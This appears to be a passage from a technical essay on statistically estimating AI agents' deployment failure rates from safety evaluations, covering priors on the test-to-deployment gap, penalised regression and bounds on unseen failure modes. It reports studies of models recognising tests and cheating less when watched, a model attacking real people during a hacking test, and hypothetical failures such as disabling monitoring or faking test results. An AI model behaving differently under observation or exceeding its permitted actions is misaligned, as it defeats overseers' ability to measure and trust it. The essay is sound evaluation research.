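Any expectation between about 0.23% and 2.0% produces an estimated gap of zero. The interval for τ is then 0.21% to 1.7%, narrower than the 0.17% to 2.7% from ignoring the gap, because the prior on τ still adds information when the estimated gap is zero.

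The formula estimates a variance from a single distance, so it would be erratic even if every assumption behind it were right. If gaps vary with σ = 0.82, it still returns zero 57% of the time. Unlimited trials would remove se² but lower that figure only to 52%. In the first row of the table, σ = 0 fits only slightly better than σ = 0.82, which software that prints only the best value would not show. The misfit at σ = 0 is 0.4 units lower, far less than the 3.84 usually required for a noticeable difference.

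A surprising result is no better a guide to the scale. In the third row, the evaluator expected 0.1% and saw 0.67%. The test may have been far from deployment, the expectation may have been wrong, or the two flags may have been bad luck. The formula accounts for a wrong expectation and bad luck only up to the variances assumed for them, and attributes the rest to the gap between test and deployment.

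Even with σ fixed at 0.82, the prior on τ makes the data seem informative about θ. An evaluator who expected a rate of 0.1% would estimate θ at −0.69, which means that the test produces flags at twice the rate of real failures in deployment. This estimate comes entirely from the expected rate, and nothing in the transcripts supports it. Gustafson described this kind of indirect learning.

A prior on the target can still be a good idea, and ignoring outside evidence about the answer is a mistake when that evidence is strong enough. *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) discusses a survey in which attractive parents appeared to have more daughters, by 8 percentage points with a standard error of 3.3. Sex ratios are so stable across populations that a reasonable prior allows for differences of about a tenth of a percentage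 point. Combining this prior with the survey data gives an estimate of 0.007 percentage points.

A safety evaluator sometimes has this kind of evidence from the previous model's failure rate in deployment. But a regulator who orders an evaluation wants to know what the evaluation adds to existing expectations, so the report should give the result with and without a prior on τ. The value of σ should come from a different source.

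### Turning judgement into a scale

An evaluator can set the scale with the fivefold claim from earlier, then test it by checking what else the prior implies. In the study of antibiotics and infant death, Greenland's starting prior for the odds ratio had 95% limits of 1/4 and 4, and it also implied 2-to-1 odds that the ratio was between 1/2 and 2. A fivefold normal prior implies 3-to-2 odds that the gap is less than twofold, while a fivefold Laplace prior implies odds of more than 5 to 2. An evaluator who finds the normal prior's odds too low but would accept the Laplace prior's odds has a reason to choose the Laplace shape.

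Some people find it easier to judge how likely an extreme value is than to give a 95% range. *Penalising model component complexity* (2014) builds priors from such judgements. Its method measures how far a more flexible model is from a simple base model, and lowers the prior density by the same proportion for each further unit of distance. This gives an exponential distribution over distance, and the analyst sets its rate by choosing an upper limit U and the probability α of exceeding it.

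Here the base model is a gap of zero. If distance is the size of the gap on the log scale, an exponential decline in both directions is a Laplace prior, and the tail statement gives

b = U / ln(1/α)

With U = ln 5 and α = 0.05, b is 0.54, as before. If the evaluator answers a different question and puts a 1% probability on a gap of more than twentyfold, b is 0.65 and the 95% limit is sevenfold. A normal prior matched to the same 1% probability has a 95% limit of 9.8-fold. People rarely give consistent answers to such questions, so it is worth asking more than one and using the wider scale.

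The paper also reports that exponential tails performed much better than Gaussian ones when the truth was moderately far from the base model, and that even heavier tails made little further difference. The choice of tail matters more for a gap than for the parameters in those experiments, because data can correct those parameters but not the gap.

Whatever the source, the pseudo-data check still applies: a fivefold normal prior should feel like knowledge worth about six coin flips.

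An evaluator who can't settle on a scale could give σ a prior of its own, such as the exponential prior that the paper recommends for standard deviations. If that prior puts a 1% probability on σ above 2.7, averaging over it produces a prior on θ with the same standard deviation as before, 0.82, but with longer tails, with 94% of the probability within fivefold and 1.2% beyond 21-fold. The trials never update σ, so this is another fixed prior with a less familiar shape. Greenland warns that putting a prior on the most influential variance in the infant-death study would obscure both what the original prior meant and how sensitive the result was to it. The reader of a safety report would likewise see one interval and no sign that it depended on somebody's choice of 2.7.

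### OpenAI's record of forecast errors

A record of past gaps would be better than any of these judgements. For language models, the closest to this is the deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. Each comparison of a forecast with the rate after release gives one observed value of the ratio for which an evaluator needs a prior.

The researchers sampled uniformly from ordinary ChatGPT traffic and had the new model continue each conversation. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real responses, using a fixed prompt for each category. The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 from GPT-5.4.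 It excluded business accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files.

The forecasts covered 60 pairs of a category and a deployment across three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Forecast and realised rates correlated at 0.91 on the log scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the realised rate. When a category's rate changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction 84% of the time. On the categories where both methods applied, it got 92% right, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual evaluation on difficult prompts.

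The simulation did not clearly beat the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not. The simple forecast is worth considering as a source for a prior on the target, because its root-mean-square error on the log scale, calculated from the published rates, was 0.76, equivalent to 95% limits of about 4.4-fold.

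To forecast from public chats, the researchers ran 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 through each model. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. Someone who relies on public chats should therefore start from a wider scale than OpenAI's own staff would.

The 20 published pairs for GPT-5.4 can be set against the two fivefold priors:

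| Size of forecast error | GPT-5.4 categories | Expected under the normal prior | Expected under the Laplace prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than twofold | 15 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Twofold to fivefold | 4 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| More than fivefold | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Laplace prior fits rather well. Estimating its scale from the 20 errors gives b = 0.56, which puts the 95% limits at 5.3-fold. A normal prior gives σ = 0.87 and limits of 5.5-fold. Both are close to the fivefold limit in the running example. This is reassuring, but the single error in the last row shows that the agreement is partly luck.

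That error was the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. A gap that large, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.0002 under a fivefold normal prior and 0.003 under the Laplace prior. If the categories were independent, the chance of at least one such miss among 20 would be about 0.4% under the normal prior and 7% under the Laplace.

Leaving out calculator hacking lowers the normal estimate of the 95% limit from 5.5-fold to 3.0-fold, and the Laplace estimate from 5.3-fold to 3.6-fold. The Laplace distribution fits all 20 errors better than the normal by 6.7 units of misfit, but the two are practically tied on the other 19. One bad forecast is weak evidence about the shape of a tail, but a safety evaluator should not discard the one case in which the method failed badly.

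A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a heavier tail. Scaled to the same fivefold limits, it gives a 21-fold gap a probability of 0.9%, or about a 17% chance of at least one in 20 independent categories. Its drawback for forecasting incidents is that the average of e^θ is infinite, so the expected number of failures would depend almost entirely on the rule that a rate cannot exceed 1. The Laplace prior has a finite average (1.41 for b = 0.54) and is a reasonable compromise for an evaluator who needs both an interval and an expected count.

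### What the record leaves out

The same grader scored both forecasts and outcomes, so the forecast errors reflect the shift δ but not the judge's sensitivity s. An evaluator can add a separate variance for the judge. If the evaluator is 95% certain that the judge's part of the gap lies within a factor of two of its central value, that variance is 0.13. Adding it to the variance of the 20 forecast errors, 0.75, widens the limits from 5.5-fold to 6.3-fold.

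The forecasts were also for ordinary traffic, and the test conversations came from the same kind of use as the deployment. Red-team trials come from people trying to cause failures, so their gap is likely to be larger and less regular. The study offers less evidence about agents. Its researchers built a simulator for tool responses and tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair did no better than chance against the best version of the simulator. This shows that the simulation looks real, but the study had no post-release outcomes to check its agent forecasts against for the next model, GPT-5.5.

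All 20 categories were common enough to count. The rarest, in which GPT-5.4 mentioned being in an evaluation, occurred about twice in 100,000 turns. The researchers note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The deployment rate for a typical category also varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed between one model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions during that time may explain some of this.

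So the study supports a scale of about fivefold for frequent failures of a chat product when the forecast is based on that product's own traffic. For a rare failure of an agent in a constructed scenario, fivefold is closer to a minimum. The record of such forecasts should grow, since OpenAI again estimates rates of disallowed content on production-like traffic before release in the GPT-5.5 system card.

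### Do models behave better when tested?

A prior also needs a centre, and any error in the centre directly biases the estimate. One reason to set the centre above zero is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in deployment.

Recognition of evaluations is common. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a second copy of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The second copy labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-evaluation samples and in 0.018% of real traffic. For simulated deployment, all the measures of awareness were within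 2.6 times the real rates, so recognition contributes little to the forecast errors above.

The UK AI Security Institute found the same in its sabotage tests. Souly and colleagues report that, when allowed to reason, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview raised the possibility that it was being tested in 17% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36%. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a rate of 96% for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in an alignment evaluation.

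A model's awareness of being tested changes the gap only if it changes the model's behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research said that removing this awareness increases covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduces such behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reviews further experiments in which suppressing the internal signals of awareness made models misbehave more.

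The size of the effect varies greatly between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line to say that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on this, tested one task, and calls the findings very tentative.

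A little arithmetic turns such figures into a centre. Let a be the share of trials in which the model recognises the test, and r its failure rate when it does, divided by its rate when it doesn't. If the model never mistakes deployment for a test, awareness adds −ln(1 − a(1 − r)) to δ. For Fable 5.2, r is 7/34, or 0.21, and for Fable 5.1 it is 0.93. Combining these with the shares of trials in which the Institute's models raised the possibility of a test gives the ratio of deployment failures to test failures:

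| Share of trials recognised | Responding like Fable 5.2 | Responding like Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| 36% | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| 96% | 4.2 | 1.07 |

The table mixes results from different models and tasks, so it shows only the conceivable range. The shares may also be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Other evidence suggests that a test can instead overstate the deployment failure rate by making the model careless. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, observe that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when no real consequences seem to follow. A security incident at UK AISI in July 2026 is an extreme case. During a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment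 Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

The effect of test awareness also depends on which clues reveal the test. Souly and colleagues separate clues in the environment, such as an implausible tool response, from clues in the task. On ordinary coding tasks, their improved test environment was hard to distinguish from real use, and the best model was right 62% of the time. On sabotage tasks, models still identified the test. A deployed model given the same unusual task might also treat it as a test and behave just as well, in which case awareness would add nothing to the gap for that task.

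### Adversarial prompts push the other way

The choice of prompts can outweigh all of this. Alongside its simulations, OpenAI's study gives GPT-5.4's results on prompts selected because earlier models had failed on them. These can be compared with the rates in deployment:

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per turn in deployment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
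| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 146 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 331 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.0037% | 351 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,234 |

Two more categories, violent wrongdoing and sexual content involving minors, had ratios of 182 and 276. The other two had no failures on the difficult prompts but some in deployment, so the rate on difficult prompts isn't always higher. The rates per turn are so low because most ChatGPT turns have nothing to do with hate or self-harm. Those turns still count, because the deployment failure rate is defined here as failures per use.

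An evaluator whose trials resemble these prompts should not centre the gap on zero. The median of the seven ratios is 276, which corresponds to a centre of −5.6. The ratios vary around their average with 95% limits of about sixfold, so a correctly centred prior doesn't need a very large scale.

The running example keeps its centre of zero only if its trials are realistic agent tasks with an opportunity to misbehave, like UK AISI's. Even then, the separate effects must add up to zero. A judge that catches 70% of failures adds 0.36, and a model that recognises 36% of the tests and responds like Fable 5.2 adds 0.34. To offset both, the scenarios must provoke failures twice as often as ordinary use does, or six times as often if the model recognises 96% of the tests. An evaluator who finds either figure implausible should move the centre. If the evaluator is unsure which way to move it, widening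 the scale is more honest than choosing a direction.

### Commit before unblinding

Every source so far leaves room for choice, and someone who has seen the count can let it influence that choice, even without meaning to. Gelman and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A researcher who gets an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2 decides that 0.3 makes sense and centres the prior there, which makes the data look stronger than they are. Another finds 0.3 too high and centres the prior on −0.3 to pull the estimate down. Enough data would eventually outweigh either prior on an ordinary parameter, but later trials can't correct the prior on the gap, so a developer who dislikes the answer can halve it by lowering μ by 0.69.

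Evaluators should fix the prior's centre, shape and scale in writing before anyone sees the results. The document should give the source of each number, and say which failures count, what threshold the decision depends on and how the evaluators will handle a run with no flags. Bias is less likely if the people who set the prior don't run the trials and don't benefit from a low estimate. A regulator could publish a default prior for each type of evaluation and ask developers to justify departures from it.

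In OpenAI's study, the team made such a commitment by registering its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. It then found two mistakes, including a baseline rate copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The test of whether simulation beat the difficult prompts had a p-value of 0.13 with the first forecasts, 0.006 with the second and 0.047 after the corrections. The researchers published all three, so readers can see how much the result depended on decisions made along the way. They say the last should not count as confirmatory.

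Sometimes the original model turns out to be too narrow, for instance when a reader of the trials finds a kind of failure that the judge was never told about. Gelman and colleagues accept that analysts revise their models after seeing data and often learn from doing so, but they say that anyone who sets an informative prior at that stage has to justify it without reference to those data. The evaluator can do that and report the original result next to the revised one.

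### Report a grid and the tipping scale

No single scale will satisfy every reader, so the written plan should also fix a small grid of alternatives. For 2 flags in 300 trials and a ridge penalty, the upper 95% limits on the deployment failure rate are:

| 95% limit on the gap, around its centre | Centre: half the flagged rate | Centre: equal to the flagged rate | Centre: twice the flagged rate |
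|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Twofold | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| Fivefold | 2.8% | 5.6% | 11% |
| Tenfold | 4.9% | 9.8% | 20% |
| 21-fold | 9.5% | 19% | 38% |

Fixing the grid in advance prevents the evaluator from stopping at the last favourable row. The grid also shows that doubling the centre weakens a safety claim as much as going from no gap to a nearly fivefold gap.

If the decision depends on a threshold T, one number summarises a column of the grid. The tipping scale is the widest gap at which the upper limit stays below T. Setting the limit equal to T and solving gives, for k flags and a best estimate τ̂,

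tipping gap = exp √[(ln(T/τ̂))² − 3.84/k]

For T = 5% and τ̂ = 0.67%, the logarithm is 2.01 and its square is 4.06. Subtracting 1.92 and taking the square root gives 1.46, and e^1.46 is 4.3. The claim "below 5%" therefore holds for a 95% gap of up to about 4.3-fold, or about 4.6-fold with a Laplace prior. The claim "below 10%" holds for a gap of up to tenfold, while "below 2%" fails even with no gap, because sampling error alone raises the upper limit to 2.7%. The evaluator has to name the threshold beforehand, because otherwise they could always choose one that the result meets.

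For the agent with no flags, the evaluator repeats the sampling recipe with wider and wider scales until the bound reaches the threshold. The claim "below 2%" holds for scales up to about 6.5-fold, and "below 5%" still holds at 21-fold, where the bound is 4.4%.

Readers who disagree about σ can still use a report that gives a tipping scale, because each can judge whether a gap of that size is believable. However, the tipping scale depends on where the prior is centred. If the evaluator expects the judge to catch 70% of failures and moves the centre to 0.36, the tipping gap for "below 5%" falls from 4.3-fold to 2.5-fold.

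In the running example, 4.3-fold lies between the two normal limits from OpenAI's forecast errors, 3.0-fold without calculator hacking and 5.5-fold with it. Whether "below 5%" stands therefore depends on whether the agent could have a failure like calculator hacking, which the test environment almost entirely suppressed. A regulator can ask the people who built the environment about this without running another red-team trial.

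## Estimate several failure modes at once

The trials cannot correct a badly chosen penalty on the gap θ. Ridge and Lasso are better known for estimating many quantities that the data do measure, but with only a little data on each. An evaluator has this problem when estimating which kinds of failure an agent is prone to.

Suppose the 300 trials were split evenly across five failure modes, with 60 trials each: deleting protected files, leaking credentials, switching off monitoring, faking test results and contacting outsiders. The two confirmed flags came from the last two modes, so the counts are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The rates below are all flagged rates in testing and don't yet include the gap to deployment.

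Maximum likelihood, which picks the best-fitting rate for each mode separately, gives three rates of exactly zero and two of 1.67%. On the log-odds scale, which most regression software uses, a rate of zero is minus infinity, so the software instead prints a large negative number with an enormous standard error. Each count is weak evidence about the true rate, since the exact 95% interval runs from 0 to 6.0% for a mode with no failures and from 0.04% to 8.9% for a mode with one.

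The counts also give no reason to think that the modes differ. The two failures landed in different modes, which is as evenly as two failures can be spread. If all five modes were equally likely, this would happen about 80% of the time.

### A common rate with deviations

One way out is to assume a single rate of 2/300 for every mode, which is a sharp assumption again. Partial pooling is a compromise between one shared rate and five separate ones. It gives each mode j a common log odds c plus a deviation of its own:

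ln[q_j/(1 − q_j)] = c + β_j

The evaluator penalises the deviations and leaves c free. With a ridge penalty, the total penalty is the sum of β_j²/σ². Here σ describes how much failure modes differ from each other. By reusing σ = 0.82, the evaluator assumes that 95% of failure modes have odds within fivefold of the common value, and that 95% of randomly chosen pairs have odds within about tenfold of each other. This assumption needs its own justification, because knowing how far tests differ from deployment doesn't show how far one failure mode differs from another.

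At the best fit, each deviation satisfies

β_j = σ²(k_j − 60q_j)

so it equals the prior variance times the difference between the observed and the fitted number of failures. A clean mode has a fitted count of 0.31 failures, which makes its deviation 0.67 × (0 − 0.31) = −0.21. A mode with one failure has a fitted count of 0.53 and a deviation of 0.32. The common rate is 0.65%, and the deviations turn it into about 0.5% for the clean modes and 0.9% for the other two. Because c is free, the fitted counts still add up to the two failures that occurred.

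A quadratic approximation around the peak gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.07% to 3.6% for a mode with no failures and 0.15% to 5.1% for a mode with one. The upper limits are well below those from treating each mode alone, because each estimate also uses data from the other four modes. The two intervals overlap almost entirely, so the estimates are too imprecise to rank the modes.

### Why the Lasso sees no difference

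The Lasso penalty on a deviation is 2|β_j|/b, which grows at a constant rate as the deviation moves away from zero. The estimated deviation is nonzero only if moving it away from zero improves the fit faster than the penalty grows. For these data, the number of failures in a mode must therefore differ from the number expected under a common rate by more than 1/b.

With one shared rate, each mode would expect 0.4 failures. The modes with no failures fall short of this by 0.4, and the two with one failure each exceed it by 0.6. The Lasso therefore sets every deviation to zero whenever 1/b is at least 0.6, which means b is at most about 1.67. A Laplace prior with b = 1.67 has 95% limits of about 150-fold in each direction. Even if an evaluator believed that one mode might well fail a hundred times as often as another, the penalised estimate would still be 0.67% for all five.

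To reproduce the ridge estimates of 0.5% and 0.9%, the Lasso would need b = 2.1, which puts its 95% limits at nearly 600-fold. With the fivefold scale, b = 0.54, the Lasso gives a mode its own rate only if the mode's surplus exceeds 1.86 failures. Counts of 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3 from 180 trials per mode give the last two modes a surplus of 1.8 each, so all five modes get the same rate. Yet if the modes were equally likely to fail, six failures would be confined to two of them only about 4% of the time.

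With so few failures, the Lasso restores the assumption the evaluator was trying to relax. As with the gap, an evaluator who wants a Laplace prior should report draws from the full posterior instead of its mode.

### Adding half a failure

Other methods address small-sample bias and assume nothing about how modes differ. Jeffreys smoothing adds half a failure and half a pass to each mode, giving an estimated rate of (k + ½)/(n + 1). This is 0.82% for a mode with no failures and 2.5% for a mode with one. The added halves come from the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys derived from the Fisher information, a measure of how much information data contain about a parameter.

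David Firth arrived at the same correction by another route. When events are few, maximum-likelihood estimates of log odds tend to be too extreme, and Firth showed in 1993 that penalising the likelihood by Jeffreys' prior removes the leading term of that bias. In the units used here the penalty is

D = −ln|I|

where |I| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. For a single mode the information is nq(1 − q), which is largest at q = ½. The penalty therefore pulls every rate towards 50%. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove both properties for a broad class of models: the estimates are always finite, and they move towards equal probabilities.

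Being finite is what the three clean modes need, but the pull towards 50% is unwelcome when failures are rare. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, show that the average predicted probability becomes roughly

(k + (p + 1)/2)/(N + p + 1)

for k events in N observations and p predictors. In their small example, with 6 events among 105 people, Firth's penalty raises the average from 5.7% to 6.4%. Five modes need an intercept and four predictors, so here the formula gives 4.5/305, or 1.5%, more than double the observed 0.67%.

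Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections, FLIC and FLAC. FLIC keeps Firth's estimates of the differences and re-estimates the intercept so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. FLAC marks the artificial observations with an extra variable so that their 50% failure rate doesn't bias the real predictions. For the five modes, FLIC gives 0.37% and 1.1%.

These choices matter to anyone who needs an overall rate, because deployment may not contain the same mix as the test. Suppose 90% of the opportunities for failure in deployment belong to the three clean modes. The last column of the table weights the estimates accordingly:

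| Method | Clean mode | Mode with one failure | Test average | Average with the deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 1.67% | 0.67% | 0.17% |
| Firth or Jeffreys | 0.82% | 2.46% | 1.48% | 0.98% |
| FLIC | 0.37% | 1.11% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| Ridge, fivefold | 0.52% | 0.88% | 0.67% | 0.56% |
| Lasso, fivefold | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.67% |

The same two failures lead to overall rates that differ almost sixfold. Maximum likelihood gives the lowest rate because it estimates a failure rate of zero for any mode with no failures in 60 trials.

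### How much a neutral prior decides

Jeffreys' prior is a common default, and Kher and colleagues use it for their sequential evaluations. To test how much the choice of prior matters when each prompt gets only a few responses, they also compared five symmetric priors, from the flat Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of its weight on rates near 0 and 1.

One of their benchmarks, JailbreakBench, has 100 harmful prompts, and the goal was to count those the model refuses more than 95% of the time. Based on the full set of stored responses, 95 prompts met that threshold. With an average of two responses per prompt, the error in the estimated count was 65 to 70 prompts larger under the worst prior than under the best. With five responses, the difference was still 60 to 70 prompts.

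To see why the effect is this large, suppose a prompt has produced two refusals in two attempts. Under the flat prior, the probability that its refusal rate exceeds 95% is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Under Beta(0.1, 0.1) it is about 82%. Over nearly a hundred such prompts, this difference of 68 percentage points raises the expected number with refusal rates above 95% by more than 60, although both priors look neutral and the data are the same.

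On the other three benchmarks, the priors disagreed by no more than about five prompts once each prompt had five responses on average. The JailbreakBench question was unusually demanding because a handful of attempts can't confirm a rate above 95%, but safety evaluators routinely ask questions like it. The sampling method also mattered. With a budget of two responses per prompt, the adaptive version had tried only half of the JailbreakBench prompts, so the estimates for the rest came entirely from the prior.

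### Can the data choose the penalty?

Unlike the gap, the deviations between modes are identified, so tuning their scale is possible in principle. With two failures it doesn't work well.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each trial in turn and predicts it from the rest, can select a scale at either end of the range depending on where a single failure occurred. When it removes the only failure in the fourth mode, that mode has no failures left, and a fit without a penalty gives the removed failure a probability of zero. The prediction error is then infinite, so cross-validation picks the strongest penalty available. If both failures had occurred in the same mode, the fit could still predict each one from the other. It would also predict the four modes without failures perfectly without a penalty, so cross-validation would pick the weakest.

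Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, found this behaviour in simulated medical data. Across 500 datasets, each with 100 observations, about ten events and one yes-or-no predictor, cross-validation chose the smallest penalty on the grid 42% of the time and the largest 38% of the time. In two illustrative datasets that differed by one event, the tuned coefficients were 13.94 and 0.06. A ridge penalty fixed beforehand, from a prior range of ¼ to 4 for the odds ratio, gave 1.54 and 0.65.

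The main study covered 88 scenarios, with up to 1,000 observations and event rates of about 10% or 25%. The tuned penalties mostly correlated negatively with the penalties that would have worked best. When chance makes an effect look large, tuning tends to leave it large, and when chance makes it look small, tuning shrinks it further. The penalty fixed in advance estimated the main coefficient well in every scenario. Its predictions were worse when the model included predictors with no real effect, and cross-validation generally did better in those cases. An evaluator's failure modes might likewise all have the same rate, which is a reason to try a smaller σ alongside the fivefold one.

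Better tuning helps when there are more events. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024) note in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* that ordinary tenfold cross-validation tends to choose too strong a penalty because it fits each model to only 90% of the data. They correct this by resampling the original data to create a larger artificial dataset, so that each training set has the original size. This improved both ridge and Lasso at sample sizes close to those recommended for prediction models. For small datasets in which some group has no events, they recommend methods built for that problem, such as Firth's. *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage* also warns that minimising cross-validated error may be far from optimal for calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates. A safety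 evaluator usually cares more about calibration than about predicting which trial will fail.

### Partial pooling in AI evaluations

Researchers have begun to use partial pooling in tests of AI systems, mostly through hierarchical Bayesian models, which also estimate σ and average over its uncertainty. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides a general framework and software for this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used partial pooling in a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Its analysts fitted some models with separate effects for each of five tasks and others that partially pooled those effects, then chose a pooled model by leave-one-out cross-validation.

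The evidence for such models is encouraging where there is enough data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that, on an agent benchmark, these models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. NIST, the US standards agency, compared a related class of models with simpler averages in its report AI 800-3. When well specified, the models gave estimates similar to the averages and measured uncertainty more efficiently, but they depend on more assumptions about the benchmark.

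A hierarchical model of the five modes would have to estimate σ from two failures. The counts are slightly more even than chance would produce on average, so a simple moment estimate of σ is zero. A full Bayesian fit would not collapse to zero in this way, but its estimate would mostly reflect the prior the analyst put on σ.

### More trials overrule this penalty

If the evaluator runs more trials and the observed proportions stay the same, both penalties lose their grip:

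| Trials per mode | Failures, clean and failing modes | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 and 1 | 0.52% and 0.88% | 0.67% and 0.67% |
| 600 | 0 and 10 | 0.19% and 1.37% | 0.21% and 1.36% |
| 6,000 | 0 and 100 | 0.04% and 1.61% | 0.02% and 1.64% |

The estimates approach 0 and 1.67% whatever scale the evaluator chose, and by 600 trials the choice between ridge and Lasso hardly matters. The effect of a penalty on the gap does not shrink like this as trials increase.

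In a study of alcohol and head and neck cancers, Hamra and colleagues likewise found that a prior had less influence where there were more data. Their weak prior changed the odds ratios by 6% to 32% for a cancer type with moderate data and by 105% to 120% for one with sparse data. They suggest using the size of the change to test how sparse the data are. For the five failure modes, the ridge prior carries roughly three to five times as much information about each deviation as the mode's 60 trials do, so the data would count as very sparse by this test.

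Theory gives some support for using a mild penalty on identified parameters. *Finite-Sample Properties of Generalized Ridge Estimators for Nonlinear Models* (Iwasawa, 2025) shows that a small enough ridge penalty lowers the average squared error even if its centre is wrong, whereas the accuracy of the centre becomes critical under a large penalty. The result assumes that the maximum-likelihood estimate exists, which it doesn't for the three clean modes. The prior also outweighs the data for those modes, so the penalty is not small.

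### A mode that no trial could trigger

If the test environment has no payment tool, a sixth failure mode, unauthorised payments, cannot occur in any trial, however badly the agent is disposed to behave. The mode's deviation β₆ then does not appear in the likelihood, so the penalty alone determines its estimate. Ridge and Lasso both set β₆ to zero, which gives the sixth mode the common rate.

Under the fivefold ridge penalty, the estimated rate of unauthorised payments, the untested sixth mode, is 0.65%, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.07% to 5.8%. Unlimited trials on the other five modes would settle their rates but still leave this one uncertain by a factor of almost six in either direction. The estimate assumes that unauthorised payments are similar enough to the five tested failures to be predicted from them. Someone who thinks that models are more likely to misbehave when money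 is involved, or that developers train harder against theft, has no reason to accept this assumption.

It is easy to make this worse by accidentally counting trials as passes when they could not have failed. If the evaluator had run 60 such trials that mentioned payments and recorded 60 passes, the model would treat them as evidence. The estimate for the sixth mode would fall to 0.45% and its upper limit to about 3.1%. These trials should be recorded as missing data.

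### How common could an unseen failure be?

Another approach is to bound the rate of any unseen failure mode without using priors. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study the largest probability among categories that have not yet appeared in a sample.

The basic bound extends the rule of three. With M known modes and a total error probability of α, the evaluator allows each mode an error of α/M, and after n trials the bound on every unseen mode is

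ln(M/α)/n

For five modes with 60 trials each and α = 0.05, the bound is ln(100)/60, or 7.7%. With 95% confidence, every mode that produced no failures has a failure rate below 7.7% under the test conditions. For one mode chosen in advance, the bound would be 5%. Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only the three modes with no failures, which would lower the bound to 6.8%, loses the guarantee because the choice of modes then depends on the data.

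They also derive a tighter bound that replaces M with an effective number of modes estimated from the counts, and they prove that no valid bound can be much tighter in general. Lowering the basic bound to 1% would take 461 trials per mode. Listing ten times as many modes would raise the basic bound only from 7.7% to 11.5%. In simulations, the tighter bound got noticeably worse only when the assumed number of modes was more than three times the true number, so an evaluator who is unsure of the list can overcount moderately with little harm.

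If the list of failure modes has no limit, neither does the logarithm. Colombi and colleagues prove that in this case, no bound based only on the number of trials and the confidence level can be both valid and useful. They offer a bound that also uses the observed counts, under the assumption that the rates of all possible modes have a finite sum.

Many rare failure modes can together be more dangerous than one fairly common mode. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) therefore bounds the total probability of all failures not yet seen, which statisticians call the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of this total is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If the 300 trials had been random draws from a single pool of tasks, with two failures of different kinds, the estimated chance that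 the next trial reveals a new kind of failure would be 2/300, or 0.67%, as high as the entire flagged rate. Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, the paper's bound remains valid however often the developer looks at the results before deciding whether to deploy.

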